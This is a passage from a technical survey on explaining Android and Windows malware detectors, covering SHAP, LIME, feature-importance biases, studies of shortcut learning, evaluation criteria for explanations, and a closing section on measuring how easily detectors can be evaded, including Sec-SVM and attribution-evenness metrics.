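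Drebin's duplicated features provide a small example. An app has either both entries for the call sendTextMessage() or neither, and it may or may not have the feature NET, so there are four kinds of app. Suppose these are equally common, and a detector gives every app without NET a score of 0. An app with NET scores 1 if it has both entries or neither, and −5 if it has only one. No real app has only one, so adding NET to a real app always raises its score by 1.

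To calculate NET's Shapley value for an app that has it, we need its contribution to each coalition of the other two features:

| Entries already known | Contribution of NET | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| the first | −1 | 1/6 |
| the second | −1 | 1/6 |
| both | 0.5 | 1/3 |

If only one entry is known, the rule takes the other from a random app, and the two disagree half the time. The resulting negative contributions exactly cancel the positive ones, so NET's Shapley value is 0 both for apps with NET and for apps without it. Training would hardly ever produce an exact cancellation, but a partial one could easily push a useful feature down the ranking, because the training data do not determine the scores of apps that cannot exist.

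The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, so that the data includes the impossible mixtures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small mean absolute SHAP value then justifies dropping the feature, and that this also holds for KernelSHAP. In the example, NET's mean absolute value rises from 0 to 1. The shuffled average describes how the detector treats real apps less well, since half of the shuffled apps could not exist.

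### Impurity importance and permutation importance

Training a random forest also produces one global measure, the impurity importance of each feature. The Gini impurity of a node where a share p of the apps is malicious is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 if all the apps belong to one class and 0.5 if the two classes are equally common. Each test in a tree lowers the average impurity. A feature's impurity importance is the sum of the reductions from all tests on it, each weighted by the share of training apps that reach the test, averaged over the trees.

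Like the path method for local explanations, this measure depends on the order of the tests. In the tree that tests SMS and then NET, with the four possible apps equally common, the impurity is 0.375 at the top, 0.25 after the test on SMS and 0 after the test on NET. The measure therefore gives SMS 0.125 and NET 0.25, although swapping them would not change the rule.

It also favours features with many values. For example, if a node holds two malicious and two benign apps, even a feature unrelated to the class can lower the impurity by chance. If the feature is present in some of the apps and absent in the others, it allows only one split, which lowers the impurity by 0.17 on average. If it is a number that differs in all four apps, training can choose the best of three thresholds, and the average reduction is 0.28. The numeric feature therefore looks more important, although neither is related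 to the class.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, warn that random forest importance measures are unreliable when features differ in scale or number of categories. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, describe a corrected version that removes the bias and takes almost no extra time. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases* points to another remedy, choosing each tree's tests by statistical significance instead of impurity.

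Drebin features all have two values, so this bias does not affect comparisons between them, but it does matter for detectors that combine permissions with file sizes or counts. In genetic data, Nembrini and colleagues also found a bias towards variants whose rarer form is relatively common. Drebin features probably show a similar bias, because a string found in half of the apps can split almost any node, whereas a rare string is absent from all the apps in most nodes.

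Permutation importance, the loss in accuracy after shuffling one feature among the test files, works for any detector. It measures the feature's effect on correct decisions, while a SHAP value measures its effect on the score. If the test set in the small-family example also has 22,000 benign apps, shuffling the component name removes it from almost all of the ten malicious apps and gives it to ten others. Even if the detector gets all 20 wrong, accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, but recall within the family falls from 100% to almost zero. It is therefore better to calculate the loss for each family separately.

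Duplicated features also mislead this method. If half the trees in a forest test one entry for sendTextMessage() and half test its duplicate, shuffling one entry leaves half the trees unaffected, and the forest may still classify most apps correctly. Each entry then looks unimportant, even if the call is essential. Shuffling both entries together avoids the problem, but one has to know that they are duplicates.

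### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes with one feature. For each value z, one sets feature j to z in all m files, leaves everything else as it is, and averages the scores:

PDⱼ(z) = (1/m) Σ_r f(z, the other features of file r)

For a zero-or-one feature, the plot has two points, and the difference between them is the average effect of adding the string. If an app is malicious when it has exactly one of two features, and the four possible apps are equally common, both points are at 0.5. The feature then appears to have no effect, although adding it reverses the verdict on every app. Plotting a separate line for each app would show this, because half the lines would rise and half would fall.

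Partial dependence also relies on scores for unrealistic files when features are correlated. Large Windows programs, for example, tend to import more functions than small ones. Computing the average score at a size of 10 kilobytes means assigning that size even to programs that import thousands of functions.

Accumulated local effects avoid most of these combinations. The method divides the feature's range into short intervals. For the files in each interval, it averages how much the score changes when the feature moves from the interval's lower end to its upper end. A file's size changes only a little in this step, so the file stays realistic. Adding up the averages from one interval to the next gives the curve. A zero-or-one feature, however, has only one interval, from 0 to 1, which contains every file. The result is then the same as the difference in partial dependence, so the method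 has no advantage for Drebin features.

### Which of Drebin's features matter?

Daoudi and colleagues retrained detectors on subsets of the features. They ranked the features of the linear SVM by weight, added them one at a time until the F1 score reached 0.8, and removed any that proved unnecessary. In a second experiment, they ranked the features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about an app's class, and added them until the F1 score was within 0.01 of the full detector's.

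| Apps from | All features | F1 with all features | Features needed for F1 of 0.8 | Component names and addresses among these | Features needed to come within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 389,957 | 0.944 | 188 | 77% | 296 |
| 2017 | 1,486,191 | 0.928 | 158 | 60% | 241 |
| 2018 | 1,331,583 | 0.925 | 156 | 61% | 1,183 |
| 2019 | 1,230,854 | 0.979 | 19 | 21% | 73 |

A detector retrained on fewer than one in a thousand of the features matches the full detector almost exactly. The full detector may still use the other features, because the retrained one can rely on a single feature where the original used several equivalent ones, as a decision tree did when it reproduced a network traffic classifier's decisions from three bytes.

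The large share of freely chosen names is a warning sign because malware writers can change them. Daoudi and colleagues changed only one name in a malicious app, a component name selected for 2019, and the detector then missed the app.

For 2019, a single feature, the call getSystemService(), gave a recall of 0.827 and a precision of 0.765. The call occurs in 97.7% of the benign apps but only 17.3% of the malicious ones, so the detector flagged apps that lacked it. It is probably rare in the malicious apps because one family, jiagu, made up 78.6% of that year's malware. Jiagu is also the name of a Chinese tool that encrypts an app's code, and static analysis cannot find calls in encrypted code. Drebin's explanations of malicious apps would not reveal this rule, because they list only strings that the app contains.

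The most informative feature in a dataset may not be enough to detect any malware by itself. In the 2010–2012 data, the SEND_SMS permission had the highest information gain, appearing in 53.4% of malicious apps and 4.3% of benign ones, but it detected no malware on its own. There were about 22 benign apps for every malicious one, so most apps that requested the permission were benign.

#### Explanations within a family

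Describing a detector family by family assumes that it recognises the members of a family by similar features. Daoudi and colleagues tested this on the ten largest families in their 2010–2012 test set by collecting the top five features of each sample. If every sample in a family had the same explanation, the family would have only five distinct features. The counts ranged from 9 for 30 BatteryDoctor samples to 48 for 98 FakeInst samples. Plankton had 32 features for 118 samples, and GinMaster had 39 for 57.

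These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because a few unusual samples can add many features. BaseBridge had 30 different features for 48 samples, but most of its samples shared most of their leading features. The lists for FakeInst and Opfake did vary from sample to sample. An average over such a family may describe none of its members well. The variation could come from the malware itself, since a family can include versions that work differently.

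### How global explanations expose shortcuts

The play.google.com feature showed that a detector can learn which market an app came from, and it can also learn the app's age. Researchers often combine old malware collections with recently downloaded benign apps, and Android adds and withdraws functions every year. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, tested whether detectors use this difference in age. They built five data sets from 33,000 malicious and 132,000 benign apps from 2010 to 2020, each with equal numbers of both classes.

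Researchers trained Drebin's linear SVM on each data set and counted the test apps whose ten most important features included a newly added Android feature. Counting apps this way, instead of averaging attributions, prevents one very large attribution from dominating the result.

| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy | Malware with a new feature in the top ten | Benign apps with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
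| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 0.924 | 33% | 49% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 0.926 | 14% | 11% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 0.954 | 48% | 67% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 0.991 | 93% | 10% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 0.993 | 18% | 90% |

When the malware and benign apps came from different periods, accuracy rose to 99%, and new features became important for whichever class was more recent. Liu and colleagues reversed the age gap to confirm that the detector was relying on age. The detector trained on old malware and new benign apps classified only 14% of apps correctly when tested on new malware and old benign apps, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector trained and tested the other way round classified 10% correctly.

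A random forest learned the same shortcut. With 154 features and a dataset of old malware and new benign apps, it reached an accuracy of 0.987. LIME ranked a new feature among the top ten for 82% of the benign apps and 0.7% of the malicious ones.

Some of the misleading features look sensible. Drebin lists getDeviceId() as a suspicious call because it reads the phone's identifier, and an analyst would probably accept it as a reason to flag an app. Android has since discouraged its use. With old malware and new benign apps, the call had an average importance of 0.44 for detecting malware. With new malware and old benign apps, it counted slightly towards benign.

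The explanations alone were not enough to identify the shortcut. Liu and colleagues also had to look up in Android's documentation when each feature was added or withdrawn, and compare the results with those from the data sets without an age gap. Even when both classes covered 2010 to 2020 evenly, withdrawn features were in the top ten for 83% of the malware and 37% of the benign apps. Without the comparison, that difference would have looked like evidence of an age gap.

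#### Shortcuts in more recent work

Similar problems still appear in *Comparison of Multiple Classifiers for Android Malware Detection* (Abedin and Mehrub, 2026), which summarised an XGBoost detector with a surrogate tree of depth two. The tree mainly tested the app's package name and the name of its main screen, and Abedin and Mehrub point out that an attacker can change both. The tree is a very rough summary because it has at most four leaves for five classes of app. The bias towards features with many values may also have favoured the package name, which the data represent as a number with a great many possible values.

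A detector of Windows malware can learn a shortcut from bytes that do nothing. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) averaged Integrated Gradients over regions of the file for two neural networks that read raw bytes, using 210 malicious and 210 benign programs. The unused padding between sections accounted for 26% of the squared attribution in benign programs for one network and 41% for the other, compared with 9% and 11% in malware. The code section accounted for about half in every case.

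These figures suggest that the networks recognise benign programs partly by their padding. But all the benign programs came from one fresh installation of Windows 11, so they may share patterns from the same compiler. A direct test would be to change the padding and see whether the verdicts change, which Perasso and colleagues did not do.

#### How long a global explanation lasts

A detector's important features can also differ from one month's apps to the next. *LAMDA* (2025) presents a data set of Android apps from 2013 to 2025 with Drebin features, and compares the 100 features with the largest SHAP values in consecutive months. The Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was usually close to 0.9. At that distance, two lists of 100 share about 18 features.

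Some of this change is probably noise. The SHAP values came from KernelSHAP, run on 100 test apps per month with 4,561 features, and its sampling error is large with that many features. On an older data set covering 2013 to 2018, the same procedure gave distances that gradually fell, so the instability differs between data sets. Recomputing the SHAP values for a single month with different random samples would show how much of the distance is due to sampling.

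## How far can these explanations be trusted?

Different explanation methods can give very different accounts of the same decision. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) applied five explainers to one classifier's decision about a malicious app. Anchor and LORE returned rules with no features in common. LIME counted the permission READ_SMS as evidence that the app was malicious, while SHAP counted it as evidence that the app was benign.

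An analyst cannot settle such a conflict by looking up the right answer. Fan and colleagues point out that even experts cannot identify every malicious behaviour in an app. A complete list would not help either, because it would describe the app rather than what the detector relied on. If a detector has learned to recognise which market an app came from, the correct explanation of its decision has nothing to do with malicious behaviour. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly.

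### Four tests

The deletion test removes the k features that an explanation ranks highest and scores the app again. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, call the result descriptive accuracy:

DA_k(x) = the detector's output for its original verdict after setting the top k features of x to 0

If the explanation found the features behind the decision, this output should fall quickly as k grows. The test can miss a feature the detector uses, because a duplicate may keep the score up. It also scores altered apps that may be impossible in practice.

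Stability is the similarity of the explanations from repeated runs. Fan and colleagues measure it with the Dice coefficient of two feature lists A and B:

2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The stability score is 1 when repeated runs on the same app give identical feature lists and 0 when the lists have nothing in common. LIME and KernelSHAP can score below 1 because they draw random samples. Gradient×Input always scores 1, and so does TreeSHAP if the forest and the background data stay the same. A score of 1 does not make an explanation correct, since a program that listed the same five permissions for every app would also score 1.

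A robustness test changes the input slightly, without changing the verdict, and checks whether the explanation stays similar. A large change in the explanation is a fault only if the detector's behaviour has changed less. Near a steep part of an RBF-kernel SVM's score, for example, a faithful explanation should change.

The last test measures agreement between methods and is the hardest to interpret, because the methods measure different things. In the three-feature example, NET has a Gradient×Input attribution of 0, but deleting it lowers the score by 0.249, and both numbers are correct.

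### Five explainers on Android detectors

Fan and colleagues combined each of five malware collections, dating from 2010 to 2018, with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They represented each app by 295 binary features: 259 API calls, 33 permissions and 3 intents. Their classifiers included a random forest of 100 trees and an SVM with an RBF kernel. The forest detected malware with F1 scores of 0.964 to 0.977, and the SVM with scores of 0.920 to 0.966.

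The explainers LIME, SHAP and Anchor appeared in earlier sections. Anchor searches for conditions that nearly guarantee the decision. LORE trains a small decision tree on artificial neighbours of the app and extracts a rule from it. LEMNA fits a mixture of linear models instead of a single one.

To measure stability, they trained forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and compared the explanations of the same app across these forests. To measure robustness, they used forests that assign malware to families. The robustness score is the average similarity between explanations of apps assigned to the same family, minus the average similarity between explanations of apps assigned to different families. The table gives the robustness scores for one collection with 36 families, using the top five features. Its times are for the detection task.

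| Explainer | Stability | Similarity within families | Similarity between families | Robustness | Seconds per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | about 0.85 | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 | 0.5–1.1 |
| SHAP | about 0.85 | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 | 0.1–4.5 |
| Anchor | below 0.6 | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.271 | 52–127 |
| LORE | below 0.6 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.154 | 71–167 |
| LEMNA | below 0.4 | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 2.1–2.6 |

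LORE's rules could also contradict each other, as well as use different features. For one app from the GoldDream family, the rule for the forest with 99 trees required the call sendTextMessage() to be absent, and the rule for the forest with 100 trees required it to be present. Both rules were meant to explain the same app, so at least one of them did not apply to it.

The robustness scores are harder to interpret, because Fan and colleagues compared different apps rather than slightly changed versions of one app. They conclude that small changes can easily alter the explanations, but their experiment does not test this. Members of a malware family can differ in many features, and the detector may recognise them in different ways. Daoudi and colleagues found that explanations varied within families even for Drebin's linear SVM, whose explanations are exact.

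The average agreement between the five explainers was below 0.3 on every data set. This is well above chance, since two random lists of ten out of 295 features would score about 0.03. Differences in list length also limit the score. LORE's rules for malware detection had about three features on average, so even if LIME's top 20 included all three, the Dice coefficient would be only 0.26. With LIME's top 5, the limit is 0.75, so the low agreement there reflects real disagreement between the explainers.

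Fan and colleagues' version of the deletion test, called effectiveness, flips the top k features and records whether the verdict changes. LIME did best: with k = 5, its features changed the verdict for 71% of the malware in the oldest collection, and with larger k, for nearly all apps. In the collection from 2014 to 2018, the permission READ_PHONE_STATE was among the LIME features needed to change the verdict for 97% of the malware.

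This test favours LIME, which estimates the effect of small changes to the app's features. An Anchor rule names conditions that are enough for the verdict, so flipping them may not reverse it if other features are also enough. Sorting features by absolute value puts SHAP at a disadvantage in the example that Fan and colleagues print. Three of SHAP's top five features there count against the verdict, so flipping them would tend to strengthen it.

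For the RBF-kernel SVM, Fan and colleagues rank the explainers in nearly the same order as for the forest. LIME and SHAP were stable, and LIME was the most effective, but its robustness was good only for k below 5. The stability test was easier than the forest's because the four SVMs differed only in the tolerance at which training stops, from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁷, so they must have been almost identical. The stability results therefore reflect little more than the explainers' own sampling noise.

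### Six criteria for security

Warnecke and colleagues worked on the same problem in parallel, with neural networks. Besides descriptive accuracy, stability and robustness, they propose three criteria:

- Sparsity: most attributions should be close to zero, because an analyst can examine only a few features.
- Completeness: the method should produce a usable explanation for every possible input. Otherwise an attacker could submit files that it cannot explain. (This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients, which means that the attributions add up.)
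- Efficiency: computing explanations should not hold up the analyst's work.

To measure sparsity, they scale the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and calculate the share that lies within a distance r of zero. The score is the area under the curve of this share as r goes from 0 to 1, so a higher score means sparser attributions. For descriptive accuracy, a smaller area is better. The table shows the results for a network trained on the original Drebin data and for one that detects malicious PDF files from 135 features.

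| Method | Descriptive accuracy, Drebin | Descriptive accuracy, PDF | Sparsity, Drebin | Sparsity, PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.847 | 0.858 |
| Gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.846 | 0.856 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.846 | 0.856 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.757 | 0.752 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.727 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.716 |

The first three methods, which use the network's internals, did better than the three that only query it. LRP passes the score back through the network layer by layer. Integrated Gradients may have had a small advantage, because its usual baseline is all zeros and the test also sets features to zero.

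SHAP's score of 0.891 on the Drebin network means that deleting the features it ranked highest hardly affected the verdicts. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero, which also violates the completeness criterion. Warnecke and colleagues explain that the random changes to the app never switched the verdict, because the network had learned far more benign features than malicious ones. Lu and Thing later found that SHAP gave many zero attributions on an RBF-kernel SVM. Both results come from sampled estimates, so they do not show how exact Shapley values would perform. Analysts can now compute exact values for a kernel SVM.

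Explanation methods can differ greatly in sparsity. A third network processed the instructions of one GoldDream app in sequence. LRP assigned an attribution above 0.2 to 14 of those instructions, while LEMNA did so for 2,048. LEMNA also took about an hour to explain the longest app in that data set.

### Newer evaluations

Later studies reuse these criteria but sometimes change what they mean. For example, *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) tests completeness by changing the top two features in small steps and checking whether the explanation changes. This is closer to what Warnecke and colleagues call robustness, so scores with the same name are not always comparable.

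In the master's thesis *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection*, Yu (2024) tested LIME, SHAP, Anchors and a method called EDC on 2,400 malicious and 2,400 benign apps. The detectors were an RBF-kernel SVM, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. Yu measured whether each method lists the same features for all four detectors. For every feature that appears in at least one of the four lists, Yu calculated the share of lists that contain it. The consistency rate is the average of these shares.

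| Method | Best consistency rate | Worst consistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.699 | 0.572 |
| SHAP | 0.684 | 0.508 |
| Anchors | 0.333 | 0.307 |
| EDC | 0.283 | 0.250 |

The lowest possible value is 0.25, because every feature counted appears in at least one of the four lists. EDC's lists for the four detectors therefore had almost nothing in common.

The ranges come from different settings of the same method. LIME scored at least 0.668 when it used the Manhattan distance between apps, and at most 0.610 with the Euclidean distance. SHAP's score rose from 0.508 with 2,000 samples to 0.684 with 30,000 and had not levelled off, so sampling noise caused part of the apparent disagreement between detectors. The rest may be genuine, because two detectors can reach the same verdict from different features, and a faithful method would then list different features for each.

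Yu also added 200 features that had the same value in every app, retrained the detectors, and compared the explanations before and after. Yu calls the result the soundness rate, and the best rates were 0.974 for SHAP, 0.963 for EDC and 0.961 for LIME. These scores are inflated, because two lists with no features in common would still get 0.625 as long as the new list contained none of the added features. The test is also easy, because a forest cannot split on a constant feature, and constant features add nothing to the distance between two apps.

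Completeness was a practical problem in this study. Three methods that search for counterfactuals found none, so Yu left them out of the comparison.

*EGAMA-RC* comes closer to a true robustness test. It tested a neural network that classifies traces in computer memory by moving the features a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error. On average, 95% of the top five features and 99% of the top ten stayed the same. However, the network used only 15 to 20 features in this data set, so two random lists of ten would already share between half and two thirds of their entries. The order of the features also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.72. In 12.5% of cases the network's verdict changed, so a faithful explanation might have to change too.

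### How conditional SHAP divides credit among redundant features

A method can pass all these tests and still mislead a reader who misunderstands what it measures. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that SHAP explains a game chosen by the analyst, which need not correspond to malware behaviour. The analyst must choose the players, the background data and the rule for missing features, and each choice can change the attributions.

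Their main proofs concern the conditional rule, which averages the score over the files that agree with the explained file on the known features. Suppose that m features all record the same underlying fact, such as whether a program is packed (compressed or encrypted to hide its code). Knowing any one of them reveals the others. The detector uses only the first, so its score is g(R₁). Let G be the score of the explained file and Ḡ the average score over the data. Then

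- v(no features) = Ḡ
- v(S) = G for every coalition S with at least one of the m features

In any order, the feature that comes first adds G − Ḡ and the others add nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orders, so

φⱼ = (G − Ḡ)/m for every j from 1 to m

If a detector uses only one of m duplicate features, the conditional rule gives that feature 1/m of the credit and splits the rest among the duplicates that the detector ignores. For example, Drebin has two entries for the call sendTextMessage(). Suppose a detector tests only one of them, scoring an app 1 if the entry is present and 0 otherwise, and 10% of apps contain the call. For an app with the call, the conditional rule gives each entry 0.45, while the interventional rule gives 0.90 to the tested entry and 0 to its duplicate.

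#### Credit for a feature the detector ignores

Exact redundancy is not necessary. Let the detector's score be g(B), so that it ignores another feature R. If R comes first in the order, it adds E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)], the change in the expected score once R is known. If R comes second, B is already known and R adds nothing. The two orders are equally likely, so

φ_R = ½ ( E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)] )

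This is zero only if knowing R leaves the expected score unchanged. Its sign depends on whether the files with R = r score above or below average, which is a property of the data, not the detector.

An example shows how the sign can reverse. A detector gives a score of 1 to apps that request SEND_SMS and 0 to all others, and ignores READ_CONTACTS. The app being explained requests both permissions. In each of two collections, 10% of apps request SEND_SMS. Among apps that request READ_CONTACTS, 40% also request SEND_SMS in collection A, but only 2% do in collection B.

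| | SEND_SMS | READ_CONTACTS |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule, collection A | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Conditional rule, collection B | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Interventional rule, either collection | 0.90 | 0 |

An analyst using the first row would report that reading contacts made the app look malicious, and an analyst using the second would report the opposite, even though the detector and the app are the same. Because malware changes over time, updating the background data could reverse an explanation in this way without any change to the detector.

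### Why interventional SHAP scores impossible files

The interventional rule avoids these three problems by breaking the link between features, but Mohseni and colleagues object to that too. The rule combines the known features C of the explained file with the missing features taken from other files. Averaged over all explained files, these mixtures follow the distribution P(X_C) · P(X_rest), in which the two parts are independent, whereas real files follow the joint distribution P(X_C, X_rest). The mutual information between the two parts measures the difference between these distributions and is zero only if the parts are independent. Otherwise, the rule scores files from the wrong distribution.

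In a Windows program, the counts of each byte value, the entropy of the bytes (a measure of how random they look) and the readable strings all come from the same bytes. Mixing features from two programs can combine the byte counts of a packed program with the strings of an unpacked one. No program has that combination, so the detector was never trained to score it sensibly.

The proof shows that the distributions differ, but not by how much or whether the difference affects the attributions. Some mixtures are only unusual. To show that the problem is common, Mohseni and colleagues measured the dependence between groups of features in three public datasets on Windows programs. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte counts, strings and byte entropy formed a correlated cluster.

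The measure for EMBER-2024 was a different one, interaction information, and it was highest (about 0.20 bits) among groups such as the file header and the imported functions. A positive value means that two groups give more information about the class together than they do separately. A high value does not support the objection, because independent features can have one too. If a file is malicious when it has exactly one of two independent features, the interaction information is one bit, yet every combination of the two features is realistic.

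Other methods also score unrealistic files. LIME does this when it deletes random strings. The deletion test does too, so it cannot be used as a neutral check on this objection.

### The duplicate-feature experiment

Mohseni and colleagues then tested the 1/m result on EMBER-2018 by adding exact copies of features and measuring how much attribution the originals lost. They used two boosted-tree detectors, LightGBM and XGBoost, which both had an AUC of 0.990 (a 99.0% chance of scoring a random malicious file higher than a random benign one). With one copy of each feature, m is 2, and the predicted loss is 1 − 1/2 = 0.50.

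For 20 pairs of originals and copies in LightGBM, the originals' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 0.495. The copies received 2.262. Mohseni and colleagues then varied the number of added copies from 0 to 100:

| | Predicted loss with one copy | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 50% | 44.6% | 44.3% |
| XGBoost | 50% | 37.9% | 28.9% |

LightGBM's losses settled between 40% and 50%. XGBoost's varied widely. Some groups of features lost more than 80%, while others briefly gained attribution.

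Mohseni and colleagues say they held the detectors fixed so that only the explanation changed, but their account of the results contradicts this. They attribute the pattern in XGBoost to how it selects splits and breaks ties among exact duplicates, and they say that additional copies enter few or no splits in LightGBM. A tree model chooses its splits during training, so if the copies were considered for splits, the models must have been retrained with the copies included.

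Retraining the detector would change what the experiment shows. If a retrained detector tests the original feature in half of the relevant splits and the copy in the other half, it uses both, so its attributions should divide roughly equally between them, even under the interventional rule. The figure of 0.495 fits this explanation as well as it fits the 1/m result. The unchanged accuracy also fits both, because a copy adds no information.

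XGBoost's results favour the retraining explanation. Some original features lost more than 80% of their attribution to a single copy, while others gained attribution. Uneven tie-breaking can explain both results, but the conditional rule cannot, because it divides credit equally among exact copies whatever the learning algorithm. More copies per feature would not make the rule's prediction fit either, since its formula gives a loss of 99% for 100 copies of one feature, far above the level at which LightGBM settled.

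The paper does not name the version of SHAP used. For LightGBM and XGBoost, the usual choice is TreeSHAP, and neither of its versions applies the conditional rule in full. Both give zero to any feature that no tree tests. Adding copies of features to the data without changing the trees leaves TreeSHAP's attributions for the originals unchanged, so the loss is 0%. A loss of nearly half therefore requires either retrained trees or a different estimator.

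The experiment shows that retraining on redundant features can greatly change a feature's rank while accuracy stays the same, which matters to anyone who compares explanations across versions of a detector. It does not show that explanations of an unchanged detector are unstable. It also does not confirm the proofs, but they hold for the conditional rule without any experiment.

### True to the model or true to the data

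One reply to the objection about impossible files is that their scores are still facts about the detector, which is a function whose inputs can be set to any values, whether or not a real file has them. The interventional rule measures how the output responds to those values. It gives zero to any feature the detector ignores, whatever the data set, which suits an auditor who wants to know whether the detector relies on a market's address. Mohseni and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues with framing the choice between the two rules as "true to the model or true to the data".

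The conditional rule instead measures how much knowing a feature helps predict a file's score. It suits an analyst who is studying patterns in a malware collection and does not mind if a feature gets credit only because it occurs alongside one the detector uses.

The reply is sound for audits, but the arbitrary scores of impossible files still enter the average and can hide a feature that matters for every real app, as in the example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. An attribution can also be faithful to the model without being evidence of malicious behaviour, as Mohseni and colleagues warn.

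### RBF-kernel SVMs and random forests

The proofs about the conditional rule hold for any type of model, so they apply to kernel SVMs and forests as well as boosted trees. An analyst can avoid all three problems by using interventional TreeSHAP for a forest or the interventional version of RKHS-SHAP for an SVM. The conditional version of RKHS-SHAP can have these problems.

The experiment with duplicates applies less directly to random forests. Each test in a forest can usually use only a random selection of the features, so it may have access to the copy but not the original. A retrained forest should therefore divide its tests between the two more evenly than XGBoost did. The pair may also gain credit overall, because it has two chances of being selected.

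An RBF-kernel SVM counts a duplicated feature twice, because every feature enters the distance between two apps, whereas in a random forest the copies compete for splits. Suppose that SMS appears twice in the three-feature example and the coefficients stay the same. The app now differs from the benign support vector in three features instead of two, so its similarity to that vector falls from 0.368 to 0.223. Gradient×Input gives each copy 0.223, compared with 0.368 for the single SMS feature before. Each copy therefore looks less important than SMS did, but their total is higher, at 0.446. The duplicate also changes the detector itself, raising the app's score from 0.632 to 0.777.

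Symmetry guarantees that exact copies get equal attributions in such an SVM, unless the attribution method relies on random samples. An analyst who knows which features are duplicates can add up their attributions before ranking them. In the surrogate SVM of Melis and colleagues, the two entries for sendTextMessage() ranked fifth and below for the benign app, but their sum of 15.4% would put the call third, after SEND_SMS and the LAUNCHER intent. In the LightGBM experiment, the originals and copies had a combined attribution of 4.32, close to the 4.08 that the originals had alone.

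## What do explanations show about how easily a detector can be evaded?

To evade a detector, an attacker has to change a malicious file so that it still works but is classified as benign. For a random forest, an exact search can find the smallest number of changes needed, but such a search is much harder for an RBF-kernel SVM. Explanations might indicate with less computation how easily a detector can be evaded. If two or three features account for most of a malicious score, changing them could reverse the verdict, but a few changes should not be enough when the score depends on a hundred features. By this argument, detectors with evenly spread attributions should be harder to evade.

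### Sec-SVM, a linear SVM with bounded weights

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, turned the argument into a training method. In a linear detector, changing K zero-or-one features lowers the score by at most K times the largest absolute weight. Reversing the verdict on an app with score f(x) therefore takes at least

K = f(x) / maxⱼ |wⱼ|

changes. Shrinking all the weights and the constant b by the same factor gains nothing, because f(x) shrinks too. What counts is the size of the largest weight relative to the others. If the absolute weights of d features add up to 1, the largest is 1 when a single feature has all the weight, and 1/d when all features have the same.

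The Sec-SVM detector solves the same training problem as Drebin's linear SVM but adds a lower and an upper bound for every weight. A weight that would have been very large stops at the bound, so training has to rely more on other features that carry similar information.

Demontis and colleagues tested Sec-SVM on the Drebin data, reduced to 10,000 features, against an attacker who knows the detector completely. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen changes. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware.

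However, Sec-SVM is harder to interpret. Demontis and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and sparsity, and Warnecke and colleagues include sparsity among their criteria for a good explanation. When most weights are at the same bound, an analyst can no longer sort them to decide which features to examine first.

Neither bounding the weights nor any other training method can prevent all evasion. With enough changes, malware can have almost the same feature vector as a benign app, and no classifier that uses these features can then tell them apart.

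### Measuring evenness and robustness

An RBF-kernel SVM has no feature weights to bound, but one can still measure how evenly its attributions are spread. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* uses two measures for this. Sort an app's m attributions by absolute value, and let F(k) be the share of the total that belongs to the k largest. Then

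E₁ = 2/(m − 1) · [ m − Σₖ F(k) ]

E₂ = (1/m) · Σⱼ |rⱼ| / maxⱼ |rⱼ|

E₁ and E₂ both equal 1 if all attributions have the same size. If one feature has all the attribution, E₁ is 0 and E₂ is 1/m. For four attributions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the shares F(k) are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so E₁ is 0.4 and E₂ is about 0.36. E₂ depends only on the total and the largest attribution, while E₁ depends on the size of each one.

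To measure robustness, the study adds ε features to each malicious app, choosing them to lower the score as much as possible. It allows only additions because removing features can easily break the malware. Let ℓᵢ(ε) be the detector's loss on app i after ε additions, which is near 0 while the detector still recognises the app clearly and grows as the score moves towards benign. The robustness measure is

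R = average of exp(−ℓᵢ(ε)) over the apps and over several values of ε

It is close to 1 if the additions make no difference and close to 0 if the detector confidently calls the changed apps benign.

Simulating the attack can take thousands of gradient computations per app, whereas Gradient×Input takes one. If the evenness of its attributions predicted robustness, designers could compare detectors without simulating attacks.

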